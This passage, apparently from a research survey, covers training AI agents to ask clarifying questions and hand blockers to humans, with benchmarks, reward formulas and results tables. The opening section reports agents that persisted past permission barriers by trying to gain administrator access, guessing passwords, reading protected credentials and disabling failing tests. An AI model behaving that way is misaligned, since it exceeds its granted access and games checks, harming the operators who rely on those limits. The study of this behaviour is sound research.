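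For each run, a program marks the step at which the agent has *sufficient evidence* of the obstacle. In one example, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent tried to edit a protected folder. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence that it needed help, because the system had denied the edit, shown that the administrator owned the folder, and refused a request to change the permissions. The agent still tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it reached the 80-step limit.

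The required evidence depends on the obstacle. One "read-only file system" error is enough, because the message includes the cause. A lost connection requires three failures in a row, because a temporary loss ends after two. For a missing software package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models with and without a tool called `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and sends a person a report on the problem. Without the tool, agents facing persistent barriers gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Chen and colleagues call this the *evidence-action gap*.

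| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, trying to read protected credentials and disabling tests. The agents found the evidence at nearly the same point with or without the tool, so the tool mainly changed what they did next.

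Even without the tool, an agent could stop honestly by submitting its work as unverified and explaining why, so the agents that persisted had another option. But the prompt for the version with the tool also told agents to hand over persistent problems, so the improvement reflects both the tool and the instruction. An instruction to stop might have achieved some of it without the tool.

"Sufficient evidence" refers to what is in the log, and the model may not have drawn the right conclusion from it. The 98.6% doesn't apply to missing information, because an undefined term, unlike a permission error, doesn't produce an error message. In HiL-Bench, even the best of the original models found only 61% of the blockers in database tasks.

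### Handing over too early, too late or with too little

The tool's effect varied between models. Kimi K2.5 made 45.0 fewer calls after sufficient evidence, and its share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73.3 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models already stopped after only about 10 or 11 further calls, and the tool reduced this to between two and four. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of its runs with persistent barriers, and its behavior changed little.

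The tool also led to a few premature handoffs. In ten of 1,632 runs, the agent faced a temporary fault and gave up without writing a repair, although the environment recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. These handoffs were rare, but they show the risk of encouraging agents to ask for help when they could solve the problem by trying again.

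Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-30B with a monitor that follows the agent's tool results. When the monitor detects a pattern such as a denied edit followed by a refused permission change, it reminds the agent to review what work is still possible and offers a partly completed report. When the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment so the agent could continue. On 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share it eventually solved from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent's success on unblocked tasks hardly changed. The model itself stayed the same, so at least part of its failure to ask came from not connecting evidence it already had.

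The reports were often incomplete. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of them and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. Terra wasn't told which model had written each report, but it gave its own reports the highest rating, 92.1%, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style.

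Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible because an agent trained only on solvable tasks never benefits from stopping, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways. They suggest using their records of evidence and recovery attempts as training signals. Such training would need temporary faults as well as persistent ones, because an agent that meets only persistent faults could earn its reward by asking for help at the first error.

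## Rewarding questions that are relevant and answerable

HiL-Bench can score an agent's questions because people wrote a list of blockers for every task. Other methods define in general what makes a question good, so they don't need such lists. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for bug reports. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, questions the person who reported the bug before a separate coding agent starts work. Its reward favours questions about the kinds of information that repairs depend on most, as long as the reporter can answer them.

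### Why not reward the finished repair

The obvious alternative, rewarding a set of questions when the repair succeeds, takes a lot of compute. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI on 1,000 issues and sampled eight sets of questions for each. Scoring every set by its effect on the repair would have required 8,000 runs of the coding agent for one pass through the issues, each with up to 30 steps. Their reward instead takes at most six calls to a judge model per set.

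The final result of a single attempt is also a noisy measure of a question's worth. Their coding agent solves 22.4% of issues without questions and 41.6% with the complete report. Suppose it attempts an issue twice, once after asking questions that recover the complete report and once after asking none, and the results are independent with those success rates. The attempt with questions would get the higher reward in 32% of such comparisons, the lower reward in 13%, and the same reward in 55%. The result also doesn't show which of several questions helped, or why.

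*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) gives a similar reason for rewarding questions when the final product is a long text. Comparing that text with an incomplete reference gives little guidance, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare. Instead, a language model playing the user lists the hidden sentences it would use to answer a question, and the question earns a reward if there are any. A question about a trivial hidden detail therefore earns as much as a question about one the task depends on.

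Training on the finished task is still possible if the task is cheap enough, like the function localization in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### Six kinds of missing information

CLARITI's categories come from comments that experts wrote while screening issues for SWE-bench Verified. The experts rated each issue's vagueness from 0 to 3 and explained their ratings. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 112 issues rated 2 or higher and sorted the gaps into six categories. They then checked 50 more issues and needed no new category. An issue can have several gaps, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

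| Category | Example of what is missing | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or where the code crashes | 65% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 37% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 33% |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 15% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% |
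| Version and environment | The version of a library | 3% |

These figures follow the paper's table. Its text swaps two of them, giving 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people most often leave out is not what the agent needs most. If the table is right, it contradicts that argument, because error information is both the most common gap and the most important one. Five annotated examples in the appendix don't settle which version is correct, because expected behaviour is missing from four and error information from three.

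### How much each kind matters

To estimate how much each category matters, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite issues with one to three categories removed. They ran a coding agent based on Seed-OSS-36B on 700 of the rewritten issues. The agent solved 43.8% of the issues when they were complete and 23.7% when details were missing.

They divided the credit among the categories using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among its contributors. If $F$ is the set of categories and $v(S)$ is the predicted success when the agent has only those in $S$, the credit for category $j$ is

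$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average gain from adding category $j$, taken over every order in which the categories can be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the version, and 45% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its credit is 17.5 points. The version's credit is 7.5 points, and the two credits sum to the full gain of 25 points.

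Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present, calculated these values for every task, and averaged their absolute size. The average was highest for error information (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend, not an established ranking.

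Absolute values also don't show whether a category helped or hurt, and they depend on how often the researchers removed it. In a linear model, a category missing from half the tasks scores almost three times as high as one with the same effect that is missing from a tenth of them. The predictive models were right more than 80% of the time, which the paper compares with a baseline of 52% for always predicting the more common result. But if the agent fails 76.3% of the tasks, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time, so the models were only slightly better unless the researchers balanced the data first.

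### Which questions a reporter can answer

An important question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the complete issue contains the answer and the shortened issue doesn't, which is close to PPP's condition for a low-effort question. They had GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano write questions about 500 shortened issues, and GPT-5 judged which questions were answerable. They then compared the answerable and unanswerable questions statistically and drew four pieces of advice from the results.

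| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Be specific | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Keep it small | Provide a 10-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
| Ask for something the user can do | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

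The advice is sensible, but it rests on small differences. The paper describes all 60 underlying characteristics as statistically significant, while its detailed tables mark only 51 as significant. As with PPP's effort grades, the bug report is an imperfect record of what its author knows. For example, someone who pasted an error message a year ago may no longer have it.

### Four stages of reward

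CLARITI's reward has four scores, each between 0 and 1. Another model, Qwen3-32B, makes the judgments behind them.

$$r_1 = 1 - \frac{\text{redundant questions}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad r_2 = 1 - \frac{\text{similar questions}}{\text{all questions}}$$

$$r_3 = \frac{\text{answerable questions}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad r_4 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\text{category}_i)$$

The first score lowers the reward for asking about something the shortened report already contains. The second does so for questions that resemble others in the same set or in recent sets for other issues, because a model can otherwise learn a few stock questions and ask them every time. The third measures answerability, and the fourth averages the weights of the categories that the $N$ questions address. The total is the average of all four:

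$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4)$$

If $r_1$ or $r_2$ is below 0.5, the set receives no reward from the later stages. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a threshold at every stage but don't give the values for the last two.

The paper also gives two different lists of weights. The first lists each category's share of the total Shapley value, from 0.340 for error information to 0.065 for external references. The second assigns 1.0 to error information, 0.6 to implementation details, 0.59 to version and environment, 0.58 to expected behaviour, 0.42 to reproduction steps and 0.23 to external references. The relevance scores in the results fit the second list, so training probably used it.

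In the export bug example from the beginning, suppose the shortened bug report mentions only that exporting a report crashes the program, while the complete one adds the error message and the version number. The model asks four questions.

| Question | Redundant | Similar to others | Answerable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What error message appears? | No | No | Yes | 1.0 |
| Which version are you using? | No | Yes | Yes | 0.59 |
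| What were you doing when it crashed? | Yes | No | Yes | 0.42 |
| In what order does the exporter call its encoders? | No | No | No | 0.6 |

The first three scores are each 0.75, and the relevance score is 2.61/4, or 0.65. The total is 0.73. The redundant question counts as answerable because the complete report also mentions the export. The redundancy check comes first because a model could otherwise score well on answerability with questions about information it already has. If three of the four questions had been redundant, $r_1$ would have been 0.25 and the set would have failed at the first stage.

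If the model had asked only for the error message, it would have scored 1.0, the maximum. Adding the question about the version lowers the total to 0.82, although the answer might help. Every score is an average over the questions asked, so none measures how much of the missing information the model recovers. Ask-F1 measures this through recall, but it needs a list of the missing information.

Reinforcement learning doubled CLARITI's average number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0, even though the reward seems to favour a single safe question. The thresholds may be one reason. If each question independently had a 30% chance of being redundant, a single question would fail the first stage 30% of the time, but a set of three would fail only 22% of the time. Another reason may be that the model gains nothing by not asking. The formulas divide by the number of questions, so they don't define a score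 for asking none. If that score is 0, asking nothing can never score higher than asking a bad question, because no score can be negative.

### The same success with fewer questions

Training began with 3,000 examples of shortened issues and suitable questions, then continued with GRPO using the four-stage reward. The training issues came from different projects than the test issues. In the test, CLARITI and two GPT-5 models questioned a simulated reporter about 250 shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified. They asked once, before the coding agent began, and the same Seed-OSS-36B agent then attempted every repair.

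| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three issues, so the reduction in questions is the more convincing result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved with the complete report. But the agent reached 54% of that rate without asking any questions, and CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between asking no questions and having the complete report.

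Even after CLARITI was trained, the judge rated only 37% of its questions as answerable, or about 1.1 per issue. GPT-5 asked about 1.9 answerable questions per issue and did no better, so CLARITI probably chose more useful ones. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. It also asked less about implementation details, although they have the second-highest weight. The reward for answerability may explain this, since people who report bugs often don't know how to fix them.

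In one test issue, Sphinx, a documentation tool, produced PDF files with unwanted spaces. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked for the intermediate file that Sphinx generates. It also asked whether the spaces were explicit or added automatically by the typesetting program, which few users would know.

CLARITI was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps that require a deep understanding of the code. A model that asks its questions before starting work will also miss gaps that appear only during the work, as most of the blockers in HiL-Bench do.

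### Removing a stage

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained versions of CLARITI without the answerability stage or without the relevance stage.

| Version | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| No answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| No relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| All four stages | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |

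Without the answerability stage, the agent solved hardly more issues than the 22.4% it solved when it asked no questions. Its solve rate was 12.4 points (31 issues) lower than with the full reward, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of issues. Removing the relevance stage lowered the solve rate by 4.8 points (12 issues), but this effect is less certain.

Why answerability matters so much is harder to explain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do active harm by filling the coding agent's context with useless text. But the version without the answerability stage asked about 1.6 questions per issue that the judge didn't rate as answerable, while the full version asked about 1.9 and GPT-5 about 3.2. If such questions did that much damage, GPT-5 should have done worst. The two versions that each lacked one stage got about the same number of answers,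 0.9 per issue, yet their success rates differ by 7.6 points. Perhaps the answers differed in usefulness in ways the categories don't capture, or one training run went badly. Repeating the training with other random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

### A judge that scores each question

CLARITI works from categories and a complete report. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used a looser reward, in which a language model simply decides whether a question is good. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to help people book restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. The agent writes its private reasoning between one pair of special markers and any clarifying question between another. The software removes the reasoning from the conversation and sends the question to the simulated user. The reward is

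$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

The first term is 1 if the markers are correct, with partial credit if the agent uses only one pair. The second is 1 if the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rates the question as good and 0 otherwise. The judge checks that the question is relevant, clear and specific, that it follows from the conversation, and that it moves the task forward. Neither term depends on whether the booking succeeds.

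Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training data, about 25,000 conversations based on MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of booking dialogues. In each conversation, the user's request is ambiguous at some point. In the test, the agent could call functions to search and book, and it succeeded if the result met all the simulated user's requirements. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Success | Turns per conversation |
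|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on example conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on pairs of conversations | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted only | 44.1% | 6.3 |

SpeakRL improved success by 20.5 points (20.14 in the abstract, apparently a slip) and shortened the conversations, so the extra questions seem to have saved turns elsewhere. But direct preference optimization did almost as well, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. This method trains the model on pairs of conversations with the same user goal, teaching it to prefer the one that succeeded with clarifying questions over the one that failed without them. It needs no judge to rate the questions. Most of the improvement may therefore come from learning that asking works better than not asking on these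 tasks.

The judge is instructed to give a 0 when the agent asks no question, so the agent can't earn the full reward without asking one, even if the request is clear. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalize needless questions and that an agent might learn to ask long or repetitive ones. Questions started at about ten tokens and grew longer during training. The researchers interpret this as a sign of richer questions, but the judge may just score longer questions higher.

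The test resembles the training in other ways. Both use the same part of MultiWOZ. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user, so an agent that had learned what Claude responds to would do well at every stage.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward for questions is a *proxy*, or substitute, for what the designer wants, which is a finished task with little effort from the user. It takes little compute and identifies exactly what was good about a question, but the agent can learn only what the designer thought of in advance. Deng and colleagues tested this risk by retraining their clarifier for customer-service agents on retail conversations, with a judge's rating of question quality in place of its information-gain reward.

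| Reward for the clarifier | Retail success | Airline success |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Judge's rating | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The two rewards, information gain and a judge's ratings, worked equally well on retail tasks. On airline tasks, which the clarifier hadn't trained on, the clarifier trained on the judge's ratings did worse than no clarifier at all. With only 50 airline tasks, the drop from 14.3% to 8.0% is about three tasks per run, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the gap between the two rewards is larger. A judge can recognize a well-written question without knowing whether the answer will help, while information gain at least depends on the answer.

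Rewarding information gain may itself bias an agent towards asking too little. When Deng and colleagues made clarification compulsory up to a fixed budget, average success rose from about 15% to more than 21% at moderate budgets, then levelled off or fell at larger ones. The trained clarifier reached only 17.8% when it could decide for itself whether to ask. The sampling settings may differ between these experiments, but the comparison suggests that a few more questions would have been worthwhile if the user didn't mind.

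A proxy can also fail to measure what it is named for. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) compared several rewards with human ratings for models that write questions about documents. The answerability reward was typically low both for questions that people considered answerable and for those they didn't, so a model could learn little from it about the difference. The relevance reward matched the human ratings much better, and training on it produced the best questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked 50 of their rewritten issues by hand, but they list as a limitation that their judge may disagree with people.

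Another problem is that CLARITI's weights are averages. If a bug occurs only with one version of a library, the version is the most important missing fact, but a question about it still gets a weight of 0.59. The weights are also specific to one coding agent. An agent that is better at reproducing crashes would need fewer error messages, so its ideal weights would be different.

Like CLARITI, *ALFA* (2025), a method for medical questions, splits question quality into parts. It rewards attributes such as clarity and focus separately, on the grounds that each is easier to measure than overall quality. This makes the reward more reliable, but ALFA doesn't adapt its definition of a good question to the individual task.

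Two other methods do adapt it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives each training task a rubric that lists its missing points. A judge records which points the model's questions cover and scores the final answer, so the signal reflects both. Li and colleagues argue that writing a rubric for every task doesn't scale. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. This is close to the decision-theoretic rule that a question has value only if some reply would change the agent's choice. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA scored higher than three other methods with each of four coding agents. It selects questions without training a model to ask them, but the same test could in principle serve as a reward.

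### A separate module or a single agent

CLARITI and the clarifier from Deng and colleagues are separate models that ask questions on behalf of an agent. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) further splits this work between two models for a coding assistant. The first decides whether a request is clear enough to act on, and the second writes a question if it isn't.

Separating the detection of missing details from coding can help even without training. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) split these tasks between two parts of a system, both built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. A model may be less likely to check for missing details while it is working on a fix.

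A separate module is also practical because it can be small, developers can attach it to a commercial model they can't retrain, and training it can't damage the agent's other skills. Deng and colleagues' clarifier helped all five agents they tried it with. DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, did only slightly better as a clarifier (18.1% against 17.8%) and asked three times as many questions.

The module's weakness is that it doesn't account for what the agent can work out alone. CLARITI can't open the project to check whether a file contains the answer, and its reward doesn't penalize a question the agent could answer by reading the code. Only the text of the shortened report counts as existing knowledge. A single agent can search first, ask about what remains unclear, and change its plan after the reply. It can also learn from the final result which answers it could use.

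Li and colleagues also trained a single model in this way, but on questions about documents and without tools. The reward combined the accuracy of the final answer with rewards for asking. On the financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model's answer score rose from 0.58 after supervised training to 0.80 with this reward. SpeakRL also produces a single agent, but its reward covers only the questions, so the agent gets no direct feedback on its bookings.

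Deng and colleagues kept their agents fixed so that they could attribute any improvement to the clarifier, and they suggest training the two together in future. None of these experiments compares a separate module with a single agent trained on the same tasks, so it is unclear which works better for developers who can train either one.

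## Which turn earns the credit for a useful question

Plain GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage, so an agent trained on finished tasks can't easily learn which turns helped. Suppose a customer wants a table for four at a cheap Italian restaurant in the city centre but doesn't name a day.

| Turn | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which day the customer wants | Friday |
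| 2 | Searches for "Itallian" restaurants | Nothing found |
| 3 | Repeats the same search | Nothing found |
| 4 | Corrects the spelling and searches again | Three restaurants |
| 5 | Books a table for Friday | Confirmed |

If half of the rollouts in the group succeed, all five turns receive an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces the repeated search as strongly as the question. If the agent asks the same question in another rollout but then books for the wrong number of people, that rollout fails and the question receives −1.

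Such errors tend to cancel out, but only over many rollouts. Suppose half of the rollouts include the question, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The question's average advantage is then +0.2, but the useful question still receives an advantage of −1 in the 40% of its rollouts that fail.

Repeated searches are common. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on booking tasks with plain GRPO and found that about 70% of the rollouts contained an exactly repeated tool call. Of the rollouts with a repeat, 77% to 84% reached the 16-turn limit, compared with 27% to 41% of the others.

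### Rewards for single turns

The environments in *UserRL* can give a reward at any turn that makes progress, so Qian and colleagues could test several ways of distributing credit. Besides the formula, guessing and story games already described, they built environments for travel planning, persuading a user, discovering a user's real intent and answering questions by web search, and they adapted τ-bench. They trained on five of the eight environments and kept the guessing, intent and search tasks for testing.

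Let $r_t$ be the reward at turn $t$. In the booking example, the final turn earns a reward of 1 and every other turn earns 0. The next table shows how four schemes credit the turns, with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 for illustration.

| Scheme | Rule | Question | Repeated search | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The turn's own reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized | The same for every turn | Same | Same | Same |
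| Reward-to-go | Later rewards count less the further away they are | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Exponential mapping | Rewards from 0 to 1 become credits from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The printed formula for the advantage subtracts the group's mean score from a turn's credit and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the rollouts succeed, the naive scheme gives the question an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, even when the booking succeeds. This may be why training with the naive scheme quickly collapsed. Under the equalized scheme, the same formula would give all rollouts in a group the same advantage, so the software presumably uses each rollout's total score, as GRPO does.

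Qian and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the whole rollout, adding up its rewards or discounting the later ones:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

The booking rollout's rewards sum to 1, or 0.66 after discounting. Without the repeated search, the discounted score would be 0.73. The discount therefore acts as a mild penalty on each turn, whether the agent asks a question or calls a tool. Unlike a flat penalty, it doesn't lower the score of a failed rollout, so it doesn't reward the agent for not asking questions when every rollout in a group fails.

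| Credit for turns | Rollout score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equalized | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |

The figures are averages across environments with different scales, so they aren't success rates. Discounting raised the average by about 0.06 for both models, but neither of the more elaborate turn schemes improved on equal credit. The booking example shows why, since exponential mapping doesn't distinguish the question from the repeated search, and reward-to-go gives the search more credit because it came later. Qian and colleagues conclude that such simple rules can mislead the agent and that better turn rewards may have to be specific to each environment.

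These small models needed a cold start, so they first imitated about 1,000 example conversations from each training environment, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the user. The main experiments used the cheaper Qwen3-32B as the simulated user in training and GPT-4o in testing. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally gave better results, but part of that advantage may come from using the same simulator in training and testing.

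Bao and colleagues tested this more directly by training one agent with a smaller simulator and another with a larger one, then evaluating each agent with both. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when evaluated with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, that pattern had disappeared. All of these differences were within the variation between evaluations.

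### A critic that sees the answer

Another approach is to train a *critic*, a second model that estimates how much each turn contributed. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the agent never sees. Its benchmark, ColBench, has two kinds of task. In one, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated user who sees the reference code. The function the agent writes must then pass ten hidden tests. In the other, the agent drafts a web page, and the user describes how it differs from a reference page.

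The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other. Let $o_t$ be the conversation so far, $a_t$ the agent's next message and $c$ the reference solution. The critic gives each message a score $A(o_t, a_t, c)$, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Bigr)$$

where + marks the better conversation, − the worse one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is small when the scores in the better conversation add up to more. Nobody labels the individual turns. The critic has to find scores for them that explain which conversations end well, and the reference solution makes this easier. If the reference code treats empty input in an unusual way, for example, the critic can see that a question about empty input was useful.

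The second stage needs no real or simulated user. The agent writes 16 possible next messages at each point in the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and the agent learns to prefer a message from the top half to one from the bottom half.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Functions that pass every test | Web pages closer to the reference than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Conversation, no training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
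| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Preferring better whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

On the programming tasks, the small model and GPT-4o both reached 40.4% in conversation. That was a strong result in March 2025, although far better models have appeared since.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the critic's access to the hidden reference solution, success on the programming tasks fell to 31.2%, lower than with training on whole conversations. But access to the solution wasn't enough. An untrained language model that used it to judge messages helped only a little, because length and format often skewed its judgments. The critic also needed plenty of data, and with only 3,000 training conversations the simpler method did better.

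A critic with access to the solution may also overvalue lucky guesses. If the reference function returns −1 for empty input, the critic will rate a message that assumes −1 highly, even though the agent had no information pointing to that value. Varied training tasks should limit this, since the same assumption will be wrong in many of them.

### Credit from what the reply changes

A question can also earn credit for the effect of its reply. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reply with "No information found" and measures how much less likely the agent's actual next action becomes. The larger the drop, the more credit the question gets. This credit counts most when all rollouts in a group end equally well or badly, which is when plain GRPO learns little or nothing. The paper reports gains of 14% to 16% over GRPO-based methods. But a misleading reply can also change the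 next action, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean the question was useful. CIGAsk, Li and colleagues' method that gives a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, instead measures how much the reply raises the probability that a model kept fixed throughout training assigns to the correct answer. On the financial tables, removing this credit lowered the answer score from 0.795 to 0.744, and using the agent being trained as the measuring model lowered it to 0.607. These results come from single training runs on question answering without tools.

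### When part of the reply gets lost

The simulated users in these experiments state every detail clearly when asked. Bao and colleagues studied what happens when some of those details don't reach the agent. Their software leaves the customer's opening message intact, but replaces each sentence of later replies with "[inaudible]" at a probability of 0.2 or 0.4. If a customer gives an order number in one sentence and asks for a refund to the original card in the next, the agent may receive only the refund request. The simulator still sees its own full reply, so it doesn't know that anything was lost. The task and the customer's knowledge stay the same, so any change in success comes from the lost sentences.

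They used the retail tasks of τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a benchmark in which an agent uses tool calls to book restaurants, hotels and trains and to find attractions. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models with GRPO, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b simulated the customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the customer's replies arrived in full and when 40% of the sentences were lost.

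| Model | Sentences lost in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| 4B | None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 4B | 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 4B | 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| 2B | Untrained | 41.2 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| 2B | None | 40.2 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
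| 2B | 20% | 34.3 | 26.5 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| 2B | 40% | 44.4 | 38.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 |

Lost sentences made every agent less successful. Training under the same conditions didn't help beyond the noise, since three runs of a single set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, more than any gain in the table. Mixing different rates of sentence loss during training, or raising the rate gradually, didn't produce a reliable gain either.

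The tests were too small to rule out a benefit of a few points. However, Bao and colleagues made 24 comparisons with the larger model on τ²-bench, across checkpoints and rates of loss, and the agent trained on full replies did better in 22 of them. The average difference was 7.2 points.

### Asking more often didn't help

The agents might have been too reluctant to ask. To test this, Bao and colleagues added a prompt with a warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete and an instruction to ask for a repeat before calling a tool. On ToolWOZ, the agents then asked five times as often after part of a reply was lost. With 40% of sentences lost, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on full replies, both within the noise.

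They also took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where the agent seemed to have lost a detail it needed, and continued each from there in several ways. The gains are relative to continuing without that detail.

| Change | Gain in reward, in points | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the lost reply | 11.0 | 100% |
| Make the agent ask for a repeat once, at this point | 4.5 | 41% |
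| Make the agent ask whenever something is inaudible | 1.3 | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 | 14% |

Asking one well-timed question worked better than asking every time. When each sentence has a 40% chance of being lost, 64% of two-sentence replies are missing at least one sentence, so an agent that always asks will spend many of its 16 turns requesting repeats. Even the right question often fails, because the repeated sentence can be lost again.

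An audit later found that 39 of the 150 conversations hadn't lost any required booking detail and that six more had partly wrong labels. In the other 105, which were labelled correctly, a single question recovered only 25% of the loss.

On τ²-bench, the trained agents already asked for lost order numbers, addresses and similar details in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps closed. The gaps that stayed open account for only about one point of the larger model's 12.7-point drop.

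Bao and colleagues conclude that the agents were willing enough to ask but didn't know which task requirement was still open. In one test, they asked the larger model which booking details the customer had yet to provide. It listed 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also 53% to 58% of those it had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already received. These figures are only suggestive because they depend on the labels that the audit found to be partly wrong. Knowing what is missing also doesn't seem to be enough, since naming the missing booking details recovered just 14% of the loss.

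Rewarding the agent for trying to recover lost details didn't work either. One version added 0.1 to the task reward for any attempt at repair, such as asking for missing information, and the other added it only if the attempt recovered a lost detail. The bonuses gave a signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% and 1.9% of groups, respectively, and neither changed success on new tasks. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

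These findings apply to replies lost in transmission, where the "[inaudible]" marker shows the agent that something is missing, though not what. When a user forgets to mention a detail, there is no marker, and the agent may well ask too little, as the GPT models did in HiL-Bench.

### Comparing turns in the same situation

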